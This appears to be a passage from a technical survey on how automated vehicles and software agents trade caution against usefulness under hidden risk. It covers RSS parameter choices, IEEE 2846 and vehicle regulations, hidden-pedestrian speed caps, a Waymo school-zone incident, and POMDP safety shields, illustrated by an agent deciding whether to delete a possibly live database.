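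Several groups have tried to take the values from recordings of real traffic. *highD*, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic, is a common source. Lin and colleagues cite one study that used it to select values for the forward and sideways RSS distances, and another that calibrated RSS for vehicles cutting in. Strauss and Mitsch cite an analysis of the RSS values on German motorways.

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) takes each traffic situation in turn and, for each kind of road user, sets a limit on every movement that affects safety in that situation. Some limits are maximums, such as the highest speed at which someone might approach, and others are minimums. Braking can need both, because a car's safety depends on how hard the vehicle in front might brake and how weakly the vehicle behind might brake.

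Gassmann, Dey and colleagues at Intel Labs added assumed hidden vehicles to RSS in *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (2022), much as set-based planners do. On a motorway bend, the important value is how slowly the hidden vehicle might be going. Assuming a stationary vehicle would force the car to slow down a lot. The most extreme possibility is a vehicle driving the wrong way.

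In the *highD* recordings, the front vehicle was at least 20 km/h slower than the one behind in at most 1.2% of the situations. Gassmann and colleagues used the recordings to derive the slowest speed that a car should expect: 87 km/h at 99.73% confidence, 68 km/h at 99.99% and 20 km/h at 99.9999%.

These speeds lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, responds in 0.2 s and can guarantee braking at 3.6 m/s², while the hidden vehicle brakes at 6.1 m/s² at most. The car then needs to see 86 m ahead at the lowest confidence level, 105 m at the middle one and 132 m at the highest. The three speeds come from the recordings, but someone has to decide which confidence level is good enough, and so how often the assumption may fail.

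The rarest cases are also the hardest to learn from recordings. Hours of flowing traffic may not include a single car that has broken down beyond a bend, and data on slow drivers may not help, because breakdowns have different causes. The assured clear distance rule avoids this difficulty by assuming a stationary obstacle from the start.

Gassmann and colleagues also compared three complete groups of RSS values in the CARLA simulator. They took the conservative group from a Chinese standard for intelligent transport systems. The last two columns of the table apply each group to a car at 30 m/s, following another car at the same speed or approaching a stationary car just out of sight.

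| Setting | Own guaranteed braking | Other car's hardest braking | Response time | Gap behind a moving car | View needed for a hidden stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.6 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² | 0.2 s | 60 m | 134 m |
| Assertive | 6.0 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² | 0.1 s | 5 m | 79 m |
| Very assertive | 10.5 m/s² | 11.0 m/s² | 0.1 s | 5 m | 46 m |

The assertive setting permits a gap of 5 m at 108 km/h, which a car covers in a sixth of a second. It does so only because the assumed limit on the front car's braking, 6.1 m/s², is hardly higher than the rear car's braking. The Highway Code's braking distances imply a higher deceleration than that, so an ordinary car could exceed the limit. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of about 23 m. The very assertive setting uses a more realistic limit for the front car, but it requires the rear car to brake at more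 than 1 g, which most vehicles are not designed to do.

In another scenario, Gassmann and colleagues assumed that their own vehicle could guarantee braking of only 0.5 m/s², so a stop from 30 km/h would take about 71 m. The guaranteed braking therefore differs by a factor of 21 within a single presentation. Gassmann and colleagues conclude that the values affect both the residual risk and the car's usefulness, and that balancing the two requires analysing many critical situations. They also note that conservative values may sometimes make a car more useful around hidden areas.

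Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) defend fixed values in *SafeCast*, which feeds RSS distances into a program that forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. They keep the settings fixed partly to avoid overfitting the program to one set of recordings, and they leave adjustment to current conditions as a future possibility. They judge the program by how accurately it predicts what drivers do, so their good results don't show that the distances are safe.

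All calibration on recorded driving is limited by how people actually drive. The Zurich measurements showed more speeding in fog than in clear weather. A planner calibrated on those drivers would assume that people commonly go fast when they can't see far. That assumption is useful for predicting a hidden car's speed but would be a bad guide to how fast the self-driving car should go.

### A standard without numbers

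The engineering association IEEE published a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. Its overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022) lists the situations covered, including following another vehicle, driving alongside one, meeting oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each situation, the standard lists the movements of other road users for which a safety model must assume limits. When a car follows another, the model must assume a limit on how hard the front car may brake. At a junction with a blocked view, it must also assume limits on how hard a hidden road user may accelerate.

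The standard does not specify the limits. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. It also leaves open how the limits should depend on where the vehicle operates and how it is meant to behave. One company could assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², another could assume 10 m/s², and both would comply.

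Its main criterion doesn't narrow the choice much. Behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Children do run out from behind parked vehicles at a measurable rate, so on a literal reading every planner would have to allow for a child doing so. But the overview clearly implies, through a rhetorical question, that a driver would not really expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment. The definition sets no minimum rate to separate the two cases.

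IEEE also published a review of 30 documents on how road users move, and its pedestrian speeds show how wide a range of assumed values the standard allows. Average walking speeds at crossings are about 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, one study of jaywalkers recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed listed is 12.4 m/s. A pedestrian who starts 1.5 m from the car's path reaches it after 1 s at 1.5 m/s, a third of a second at 4.6 m/s, and an eighth of a second at 12.4 m/s. If the car takes half a second to respond, it has any time to brake only at the slowest of these three speeds.

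IEEE 2846 lists questions that a developer must answer, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the answers. The list is useful because an unstated assumption is hard to criticise. However, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The overview therefore goes too far in claiming that other safety standards ensure only good engineering practice, and that IEEE 2846 alone "provides a framework for acceptable risk".

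The group has since completed an amendment and a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*. The guide describes ways to find values for a given situation, type of road and kind of road user, and to update them as the situation develops. It also covers how to validate the assumptions against different performance targets, but the user has to choose which target to apply.

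### What regulators have fixed

In its January 2022 overview, IEEE found only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE reads this threshold as what a car can reasonably expect, but the rule concerns the automated car's own braking, so it only indirectly limits what other drivers might do.

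The German figure is well above the 6.1 m/s² in the Chinese standard that Gassmann and colleagues used. With their other conservative values unchanged, a car at 108 km/h would have to stay 89 m behind another car under the German assumption and 60 m under the Chinese one. Letting public bodies set the values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want, does not by itself ensure that they will choose the same ones.

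The EU has gone into more detail on hidden pedestrians. Its Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, aims to set the parameters of relevant traffic scenarios for manufacturers and authorities, according to one of its recitals. Graubohm and colleagues report that the regulation requires vehicles to show "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians and cyclists when a critical situation could be imminent, but does not describe this behaviour or give a speed.

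The EU also requires the vehicle to avoid a crossing pedestrian if the time to collision is above a minimum. That minimum rises with the vehicle's speed. Some such increase follows from the physics of braking, since a car that reacts in time t and brakes at a can stop if the time to collision is at least

t + v/(2a)

With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s², this comes to 1.6 s at 30 km/h and 2.1 s at 50 km/h. If a child steps out 1.8 s ahead of the car, a rule based on this formula would require the slower car to avoid the child, but not the faster one. The rule can therefore be a fair test of the car's reaction and still leave out the decision that mattered most, how fast to approach the parked van.

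The EU regulation requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision with a pedestrian who crosses from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some situations. A pedestrian moving at 5 km/h, the speed used in the EU's tests, who appears 1 m from the car's path reaches it in 0.72 s. A car braking at 6.5 m/s² needs 0.85 s to slow by 20 km/h, even with no reaction time. Young children can run at twice the test speed, which halves the time available. As of 2023, the prescribed tests did not include a child emerging from behind an obstacle.

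In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approvals that countries then recognise reciprocally. United Nations (2026) notified governments that this regulation would count as adopted unless they objected within six months.

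The other is a global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation requires manufacturers to manage safety systematically and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also document a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle can drive safely, and monitor the vehicles after they go into service.

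The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this requirement, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level of safety, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or use a behaviour-based approach.

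A reference driver makes the comparison concrete, but modelling one also requires assumptions. With a reaction time of 1 s and dry-road braking, a reference driver who sees a child 20 m ahead avoids a collision at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h. Whoever builds the model therefore has to assume how fast a careful driver passes a parked van, even though the model was meant to determine that speed.

The UN regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under draft British guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car may still slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even though others have to adapt. A car that crept past every parked vehicle would be harder to defend. A manufacturer must therefore find a speed that satisfies both requirements and justify it to the approval authority.

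China may give manufacturers less freedom. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation would build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, came out in July and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Whether developers should decide

Graubohm and colleagues object to leaving these decisions to developers, arguing that they go beyond a developer's competence and call for a public debate. A human driver chooses a speed and has to defend it after an accident, whereas a developer chooses the speed for an entire fleet, and with it which pedestrians the cars will be unable to avoid. Graubohm and colleagues suggest that the public might accept that some of these collisions are unavoidable, or pay to redesign streets so that people can't step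 out from hidden places right beside the traffic.

The objection is less convincing for brakes and tyres. Engineers can measure how well their own car stops, and a public debate would not improve the measurement. The IEEE 2846 working group included universities and governments as well as companies, so developers did not write the standard alone. A single legal value for every road and season would also bring back the problem that Koopman and colleagues found with a single worst case.

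Graubohm and colleagues have the better argument about the child behind the van, because no test of brakes or sensors can show how much traffic delay is acceptable to prevent one collision. Under the British proposal, the manufacturer would explain its choice to an approval authority, though pedestrians on that street might still not learn what the car is programmed to assume about them. This would still improve on Mobileye's pedestrian criteria, whose assumptions were never disclosed.

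A public authority could set an acceptable rate of collisions with people who step into the road from hidden places, and let developers show that their assumed values meet it. Engineers would still make the engineering decisions, but someone accountable for the risk would decide how much is acceptable. To check the developers' results, the authority would need to know how often people step out like this where the cars will operate. Graubohm and colleagues say this frequency is needed to quantify the residual risk, but neither RSS nor IEEE 2846 provides it.

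## How much usefulness does caution cost?

To decide how many collisions with hidden pedestrians are acceptable, a public authority would need to know how much avoiding them would inconvenience everyone else on the road. Graubohm and colleagues measured this in a simulation by timing the journey of a car that had to obey a strict speed cap beside parked vehicles.

### A street with three parked vans

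The cap applies the stopping-distance formula to a person nobody can see. Suppose someone is hidden just beyond the front of a parked van and walks straight out. Their path meets the edge of the car's path at a possible collision point, a distance s ahead of the car. The car has to be able to stop before that point, so its limit is the one that the assured clear distance rule sets for a clear view of s:

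v = √(a²t² + 2·a·s) − a·t

where t is its reaction time and a its braking rate. The cap applies only while the hidden person could still get in front of the car. Someone who is a distance d from the car's path and walks at speed w needs d/w seconds to reach it, and the car needs s/v seconds to reach the collision point. The cap ends once the car would get there first, or once its sensors can see past the front of the van. Graubohm and colleagues leave out people who run into the side of the car, because they could do that even if it were stationary.

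The moderate version assumes a pedestrian speed of 1.6 m/s, slightly faster than the child dummy in European braking tests. It allows 1 s for reaction, including the time the brakes take to act, and assumes a braking rate of 6.5 m/s², at the low end of what ordinary cars achieve. An extreme version assumes slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint.

Suppose a car passes a single large camper van on a 50 km/h road, with 1 m of space between them. Under the moderate assumptions, the speed cap begins to slow the car about 20 m before the van, then falls below 1 m/s for a short distance. Under the extreme assumptions, the cap is already less than half the speed limit 50 m before the van.

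In a harder test, oncoming traffic on a 30 km/h street forces the car to pass only 32.5 cm from three such vans.

| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed cap | None | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed beside the vans | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Average speed over the whole stretch | 8.33 m/s | 4.82 m/s | 1.84 m/s |
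| Travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The moderate assumptions add 12.3 s to the drive along a stretch of about 140 m, or nearly a minute and a half per kilometre of such street. Under the extreme assumptions, the lowest speed cap is 23 metres an hour. Even under the moderate assumptions, the car brakes almost to a standstill at each van, which Graubohm and colleagues call extremely uncomfortable. They also expect the effect on traffic to be unacceptable.

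### Room to the side

Much of this cost comes from passing so close to the vans. A car driving at the cap always needs more than its reaction time to reach the collision point, because it has to have room to react and then brake. With a reaction time of 1 s, anyone hidden within 1.6 m of the car's path can therefore get there first, however slowly the car is going. The cap keeps falling until the sensors can see past the van. If the hidden person is further away, the cap ends sooner, when the car has slowed to

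v = 2·a·(d/w − t)

| Distance from the hidden person to the car's path | Lowest speed the cap requires |
|---|---|
| 1.6 m or less | Close to a standstill |
| 2 m | 12 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 26 km/h |
| 3 m | 41 km/h |

Where the road has room, moving over by a metre and a half can therefore avoid almost all of the delay. The delay also depends on where the sensors are. The simulated car had one at each front corner. With sensors only on the roof or windscreen, it would have to creep further forward to see past a tall van. Beside low cars, a roof sensor might see over the bonnet and let the car rule out a hidden person much earlier.

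Driving slowly does not remove all the risk. Cars may brake at less than 1 m/s² in winter, people can run at over 10 m/s, and a child might jump out of one of the parked vehicles. The moderate cap lets a car pass at 41 km/h with 3 m of space to the side. If a child runs out at 10 km/h when the car is 15 m away, the car hits the child at about 33 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that their cap prevents collisions only in some situations and is not a suitable solution by itself.

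Koopman and colleagues suggest introducing automated vehicles gradually. A new vehicle could stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions. At that speed it can stop quickly and is less likely to kill a pedestrian. It could then go faster only in conditions that engineers have since validated. This limits the early risk, but other drivers would have to put up with a slow vehicle in the meantime.

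### A lane of motorway traffic

On a motorway, caution means longer gaps, so fewer cars can use each lane. *Vehicle automation and freeway 'pipeline' capacity in the context of legal standards* (Le Vine, Kong and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many automated cars could pass per hour under two readings of the assured clear distance rule. Under the weaker reading, each car must avoid hitting the car ahead if that car brakes. Under the stronger reading, it must also be able to stop for a stationary object, such as debris, that stays hidden until the car ahead has passed over it.

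The cars travel at 70 mph (113 km/h), react in 0.4 s and brake as hard as they can. Their braking rates vary slightly from stop to stop, by an amount based on track tests, so any gap has some chance of being too short. The table shows the number of cars per lane per hour for different levels of that risk.

| Chance of a crash if an emergency occurs | Avoiding the car ahead | Avoiding a hidden stationary object |
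|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,108 | 1,367 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,426 | 1,399 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,953 | 1,437 |
| 1 in 2 | 6,153 | 1,501 |

Allowing for the hidden object cuts the lane's capacity by two thirds. Accepting a hundred times more risk, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, raises that reduced capacity by only about 2%. Capacity here therefore depends far more on the assumption about the hidden road than on the level of certainty required of the brakes. RSS avoids most of this loss by allowing the assumption that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it.

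This is harder to compare with human drivers, because one standard traffic model gives a lane's capacity at 70 mph as 1,400 cars an hour and another gives about 2,470. Under the stronger reading, capacity would roughly match the first figure and fall far short of the second.

Human drivers also achieve some of their road capacity by breaking the rule. Le Vine and colleagues checked recordings from a congested Californian freeway against the weaker reading. Even if every driver could brake as hard as the car allowed, drivers followed too closely between 1.5% and 49% of the time, depending on the assumed reaction time. A manufacturer could not easily let its cars do the same, since the software would record the decision to follow that closely.

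Limiting braking for passenger comfort also reduces capacity. Capacity reaches 4,108 cars an hour only if passengers accept emergency braking near the car's physical limit. If the following car plans to brake at no more than 5 m/s², capacity under the weaker reading falls to 1,893. If it brakes no harder than a high-speed train, only 132 cars an hour can pass. These calculations leave out sensor errors, merging and mixed traffic, so they are better for comparing rules than for forecasting traffic.

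### Whether RSS slows traffic

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, who developed RSS, argue in *Vision Zero* (2018) that safety need not come at the expense of traffic flow. They object to measures such as speed bumps because slowing from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take about two thirds longer. They propose fitting ordinary cars with a system that brakes gently whenever the driver comes closer than the RSS safe distance.

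Existing emergency braking activates only when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed. A car driving 3 cm behind another at 36 km/h may not trigger it if their speeds are almost equal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that intervening earlier would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They cite a 64% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with injuries for cars with existing warning and braking systems.

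They argue from the system's design that it preserves traffic flow, but they don't simulate traffic, and their own formulas imply that braking gently at first requires a longer gap between cars. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car needs a 56 m gap if it brakes fully at once, but 86 m if its braking builds up steadily over two seconds. For cars 5 m long, that reduces the capacity of a lane from about 1,760 cars an hour to 1,190. Stronger assumed braking would shorten both gaps, so whether the system slows traffic depends on the chosen values.

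RSS can be made less cautious without assuming anything more about other drivers. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested RSS on 6,146 car-following situations recorded in Shanghai and found it overly conservative. They replaced the formula's maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier, a change similar to the one Crisafulli and colleagues had proved safe, and added a small gap for when the cars are stationary.

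The modified cars drove faster and kept shorter gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the 223 near-crashes in the recordings less severe. With one of the two controllers tested, the modified version raised the average shortest time to collision in most of these cases from 1.65 s to 4.08 s.

### Letting cars share what they know

Cars can also shorten their gaps by exchanging information. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) compares RSS with a model for cars that send each other messages. The connected cars used the road about 17% more efficiently at 40 km/h, 29% at 80 km/h and 38% at 120 km/h. The comparison favours them because it uses pairs in which the rear vehicle brakes better than the front one. The gain also depends heavily on message delay. With instant messages, cars at 120 km/h could follow 0.165 s apart,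 but no real system is that fast.

Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving*, simulated a four-way junction without traffic lights. Under their version of RSS, congestion began when 200 cars an hour arrived in each lane, with an average delay of about 20 s. Congestion began at 400 cars an hour per lane when cars shared their intended directions and negotiated in pairs, and at 600 when a planner set the order of all nearby cars together.

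Their version of RSS overstates how much caution slows traffic, though, because it allows only one car into the junction at a time when the cars' routes are unknown. The original model requires a car to respond to every route another might take, but two cars whose possible routes never meet could cross together. Sharing intentions could still plausibly help, since a car that knows another is turning right no longer has to allow for it going straight on. Like tracking hidden areas over time, this lets cars go faster by ruling out possibilities instead of ignoring them.

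### A robot at a blind corner

Another option is to estimate how dangerous the unseen space is and go faster when the estimated danger is low. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015) tried this in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* with a radio-controlled car that uses a laser scanner. They compared this approach with a planner that follows the assured clear distance rule, treating every unseen patch of floor as a possible obstacle.

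The cautious planner slows from 4 m/s to 1 m/s as it approaches a blind corner in a hallway. The learning planner takes the corner at 6 m/s, too fast to stop within the space it can see, because it has learned from similar hallways that the floor around the turn is usually clear.

The learning planner scores each possible manoeuvre by adding the time it takes, the estimated time from there to the goal, and a crash penalty multiplied by the predicted probability of a crash. It chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. If a crash counted as 100 s of delay (an invented figure), the planner would choose a manoeuvre with an extra 0.5% chance of crashing if it saved more than half a second.

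Ideally, the planner would work out that probability from a belief about what buildings look like, but nobody has an accurate probability for every possible floor plan. Richter and colleagues instead learn the risk from four measurements:

- the distance to the nearest known obstacle along the manoeuvre
- the average visible distance ahead
- the length of the clear straight path
- the speed at the end of the manoeuvre

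Each example starts with a simulated car placed at random in a known map and given a random manoeuvre. A separate planner with access to the whole map then checks whether the car could still avoid a crash over the next 6 m.

A planner trained in hallways could be badly wrong in a forest, so Richter and colleagues build the stopping rule into the planner's initial estimates of risk. Plenty of relevant examples will outweigh those estimates, but without any, the planner goes back to making sure it can stop within the space it can see.

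The learning planner was 80% faster than the cautious one in familiar surroundings. It exceeded 8 m/s in cluttered indoor spaces, and Richter and colleagues report no crashes in their simulations or experiments. But tests without crashes can't rule out a low crash rate. After 100 runs without a crash, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The method also assumes that nothing in the building moves and that the robot can recover from a crash and continue. Those assumptions suit a model car in an empty hallway. A child behind a van can move, and the penalty for hitting the child would have to be so high that the planner might slow down at almost every van anyway.

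The stopping rule still limits fast off-road vehicles. The vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) covered about 3.3 km of rough ground at an average of 6.2 m/s. It slowed for tall grass because its sensors could not confirm the space was clear.

### When a cautious robot freezes

A robot in a crowd can see most of the people around it but not where they will go next. Suppose people stand 3 m apart and can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second, the areas they could have reached touch, and soon afterwards no path through the crowd is guaranteed to stay clear. A robot that moves only when it has such a guarantee will stop or make pointless detours. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

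Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate predictions alone would not solve the problem. In a dense crowd, the gaps between people may be too narrow for the robot even if it knows exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. A planner that first predicts everyone else's path and then looks for a gap does not account for this.

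Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming that everyone tries to avoid everyone else. Trautman and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria, where the less cautious assumption about other people was also the safer one. At about one person per square metre, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their most developed cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely.

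The robot still depends on people making room, much as an RSS car depends on the car ahead not braking too hard. In the cafeteria, the robot could watch whether people reacted and adjust if they did not. A driver approaching a van cannot see how a child hidden behind it reacts, and the child may not have seen the car either.

### Where Waymo has set the balance

Driverless taxis have to choose how fast to pass such vans every day. In Waymo's published comparisons, its cars have injury crashes at roughly a fifth of the rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The cars also keep up with ordinary city traffic, so avoiding most injuries evidently does not require crawling past every parked vehicle. But an overall crash rate does not separate the benefit of slowing down in advance from that of reacting quickly.

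On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo, its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from its modeling that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

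That comparison is good evidence that the car reacted quickly. It does not test the car's approach speed, because the modelled driver starts from the same situation. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby.

Driving about 1 mph slower might have let the car stop in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the stretch of road that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from about 16 mph. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures.

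The stricter rules would have required the car to go slower or keep further away. Under the moderate Braunschweig assumptions, 27 km/h is acceptable only if a hidden person would be at least 2.5 m from the car's path. Waymo's car also seems to have failed Mobileye's test, which requires the car to be slower on average than the child. If it braked evenly, it averaged at least 18 km/h, which is faster than most young children can run.

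Waymo seems to accept some risk from hidden children so that its cars can drive at a normal speed, and to rely on fast braking to reduce the harm. It chose caution at dark traffic lights, where its cars waited for human confirmation even when the delays began to block streets.

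## How does worst-case reasoning about hidden state work for agents in general?

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which some planners use for blocked views, can describe any agent acting on incomplete information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines a POMDP by the probability of each starting state, of each next state after an action, and of each observation in a given state, along with the reward for each action in each state.

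In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an agent that knew the state could ignore the past. Because the agent receives only observations and never the state, it has to remember what it has seen and done, in the form of a belief or a consistent set.

### Deleting a database

Suppose someone tells an agent to delete an old database, which is either an unused test copy or still in live use. With invented figures, deleting a test copy is worth 1, deleting a live database is worth −1,000, and leaving the database alone is worth 0. Checking which it is always gives the right answer but subtracts 0.05.

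If p is the probability that the database is live, the expected values are

delete at once: (1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p

check, then delete only a test copy: (1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.95 − p

| Chance that the database is live | Delete at once | Check first | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
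| 1 in 100 | −9.01 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 97 in 100 | −970 | −0.02 | 0 |

Deleting at once is better than doing nothing if p is below 1 in 1,001. But checking first is better than deleting at once if p is above 1 in 20,000, because the expected loss it prevents, 1,000p, is then greater than the 0.05 lost by checking. The same comparison, p × L > c, applied to the parked van, where the precaution was slowing down rather than checking.

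The worst-case rule forbids deleting without checking whenever p is above zero. It still allows the agent to check, so when p is between 1 in 20,000 and 95%, the agent should check before deleting under either approach.

Worst-case and expected-cost reasoning lead to different actions when a live database is very unlikely. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 databases and one is live. Checking them all costs 5,000 and prevents a single loss of 1,000, so the worst-case rule wastes money. If ten are live, deleting without checking loses 10,000, so checking is the better policy. The rule costs 5,000 in both cases and doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely a database is to be live. It is much more expensive when no check exists, because the agent then gives up the full benefit of every deletion.

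Real checks can also be wrong. Suppose 1% of old databases are live, and the check mistakes one live database in 100 for a test copy. If the check identifies a database as a test copy, there is still a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that it is live. An agent that maximises expected value would run a second, independent check and delete the database if that check gave the same result. An agent following a strict worst-case rule could never delete it, because no number of fallible checks can rule out that the database is live.

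The worst-case rule also permits small losses. It rules out only actions that could lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as the loss of a live database, and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. An agent that simply maximised its worst possible result would leave the database alone without running even a perfect check, because checking loses 0.05 if the database turns out to be live.

### A shield on the consistent set

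A shield blocks any proposed action that could take the agent outside the set of states known to be safe. The agent can be a learning system that nobody has analysed, much like the complex planner that a simple RSS module supervises. Carr and colleagues base their shield on the consistent set, which they call the "belief support" because it contains exactly the states to which a belief gives a probability above zero.

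The shield works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a program works out which consistent sets are "winning". From a winning set, the agent has some way of acting that never reaches a bad state and is certain, with probability one, to reach a goal eventually.
2. After each action, the shield updates the consistent set to fit the new observation.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the shield works out the consistent set that would result from each possible observation. It allows the action only if all of those sets are winning.

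For the database, the first consistent set is {test, live}. The shield blocks deletion because it could destroy a live database. Checking narrows the set to either {test} or {live}. The agent may delete the database if the set is {test}. If the set is {live}, it may report back and stop, as long as the designers count this as a goal.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) proved in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that every subset of a winning set is also winning. Ruling out possibilities therefore never takes away a safe course of action, and it may add one. But combining two winning sets can produce a set that isn't winning. Suppose an agent must delete one of two databases, A and B, one of which is live. If it knows that A is live, or knows that B is, it can safely delete the other. If it doesn't know which is live and can't check, it has no safe deletion.

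The calculation needs no probabilities, because whether a belief is winning depends only on which states it allows. Designers only have to list the possible changes of state. If the shield's only task is to avoid bad states, they can also list some changes that never happen, which makes it stricter but not less safe. Leaving out a change that can happen invalidates the guarantee.

Carr and colleagues tested their shield on agents learning to solve six simulated grid puzzles. An agent using one standard learning method reached a forbidden state in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes per puzzle without the shield, and never with it. Telling an unshielded agent which states were possible helped it to learn but did not make it safe. Removing the shield suddenly partway through training led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27, so the agents had learned some caution from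 the shield but not enough to avoid every violation.

In one puzzle, an agent must reach a door without meeting a faster robot. It can see only two squares away unless it spends a turn scanning the whole grid. A shield blocks any move that could lead to a collision, however unlikely. When the shield blocked two moves because the robot might be nearby, the agent scanned. But many of the collisions that the shield prevented were very unlikely, so the shielded agent scored only slightly better than the unshielded one.

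### What the shield costs to compute

The number of consistent sets grows extremely fast. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts about a computer system give 1,024 possible states, and those states can form about 10³⁰⁸ different sets.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) show in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether an agent can be certain of staying safe is, in general, EXPTIME-complete. The time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states, and no method can avoid this in every case. The agent may also need an exponentially large memory to carry out the safe strategy.

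Finding the highest probability with which an agent can stay safe is harder than the worst-case question, which a program can always answer given enough time. The probability problem is undecidable, and no program can solve it for every POMDP, even approximately. This result assumes no limit on the number of steps the agent takes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead seeks probabilistic guarantees over a fixed number of steps.

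Many practical problems are easier than the worst case. Junges and colleagues start from the goal and use a logic solver to find simple plans that lead there safely. Later plans then only have to reach a situation that has already been solved. The method can miss some winning sets, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but still safe. It has handled problems with billions of consistent sets. The later grid puzzles were much smaller, and the shield for one with 331 states took 19 seconds to compute.

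### When no action is safe in every state

Leaving the database alone was harmless in the example, but in other cases it could cause harm. Suppose the disk is nearly full, a live service will crash tonight unless the agent deletes something, and nobody can check the database in time. Deleting the database is unacceptable if it is live, and waiting is unacceptable if it is a test copy, so a strict worst-case rule forbids both and gives the agent no guidance.

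Carr and colleagues note that a shield designed only to avoid bad states can block every action. Their shield also requires a route to a goal, so it keeps the agent out of dead ends. This works only if the agent starts in a winning set, from which it can reach the goal while avoiding bad states.

Otherwise designers have to weaken the rule. They can exclude some states by assumption, as RSS does with its reasonable assumptions. They can give less weight to improbable states, or have the agent ask someone for help.

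*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a shield that discounts improbable states. The shield tracks a range of beliefs and allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, the action is admissible with at least a chosen probability. Suppose the chance that the database is live is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Deleting it is then safe with a probability of at least 99.8%, so the shield permits deletion at a 99.5% threshold but not at 99.9%.

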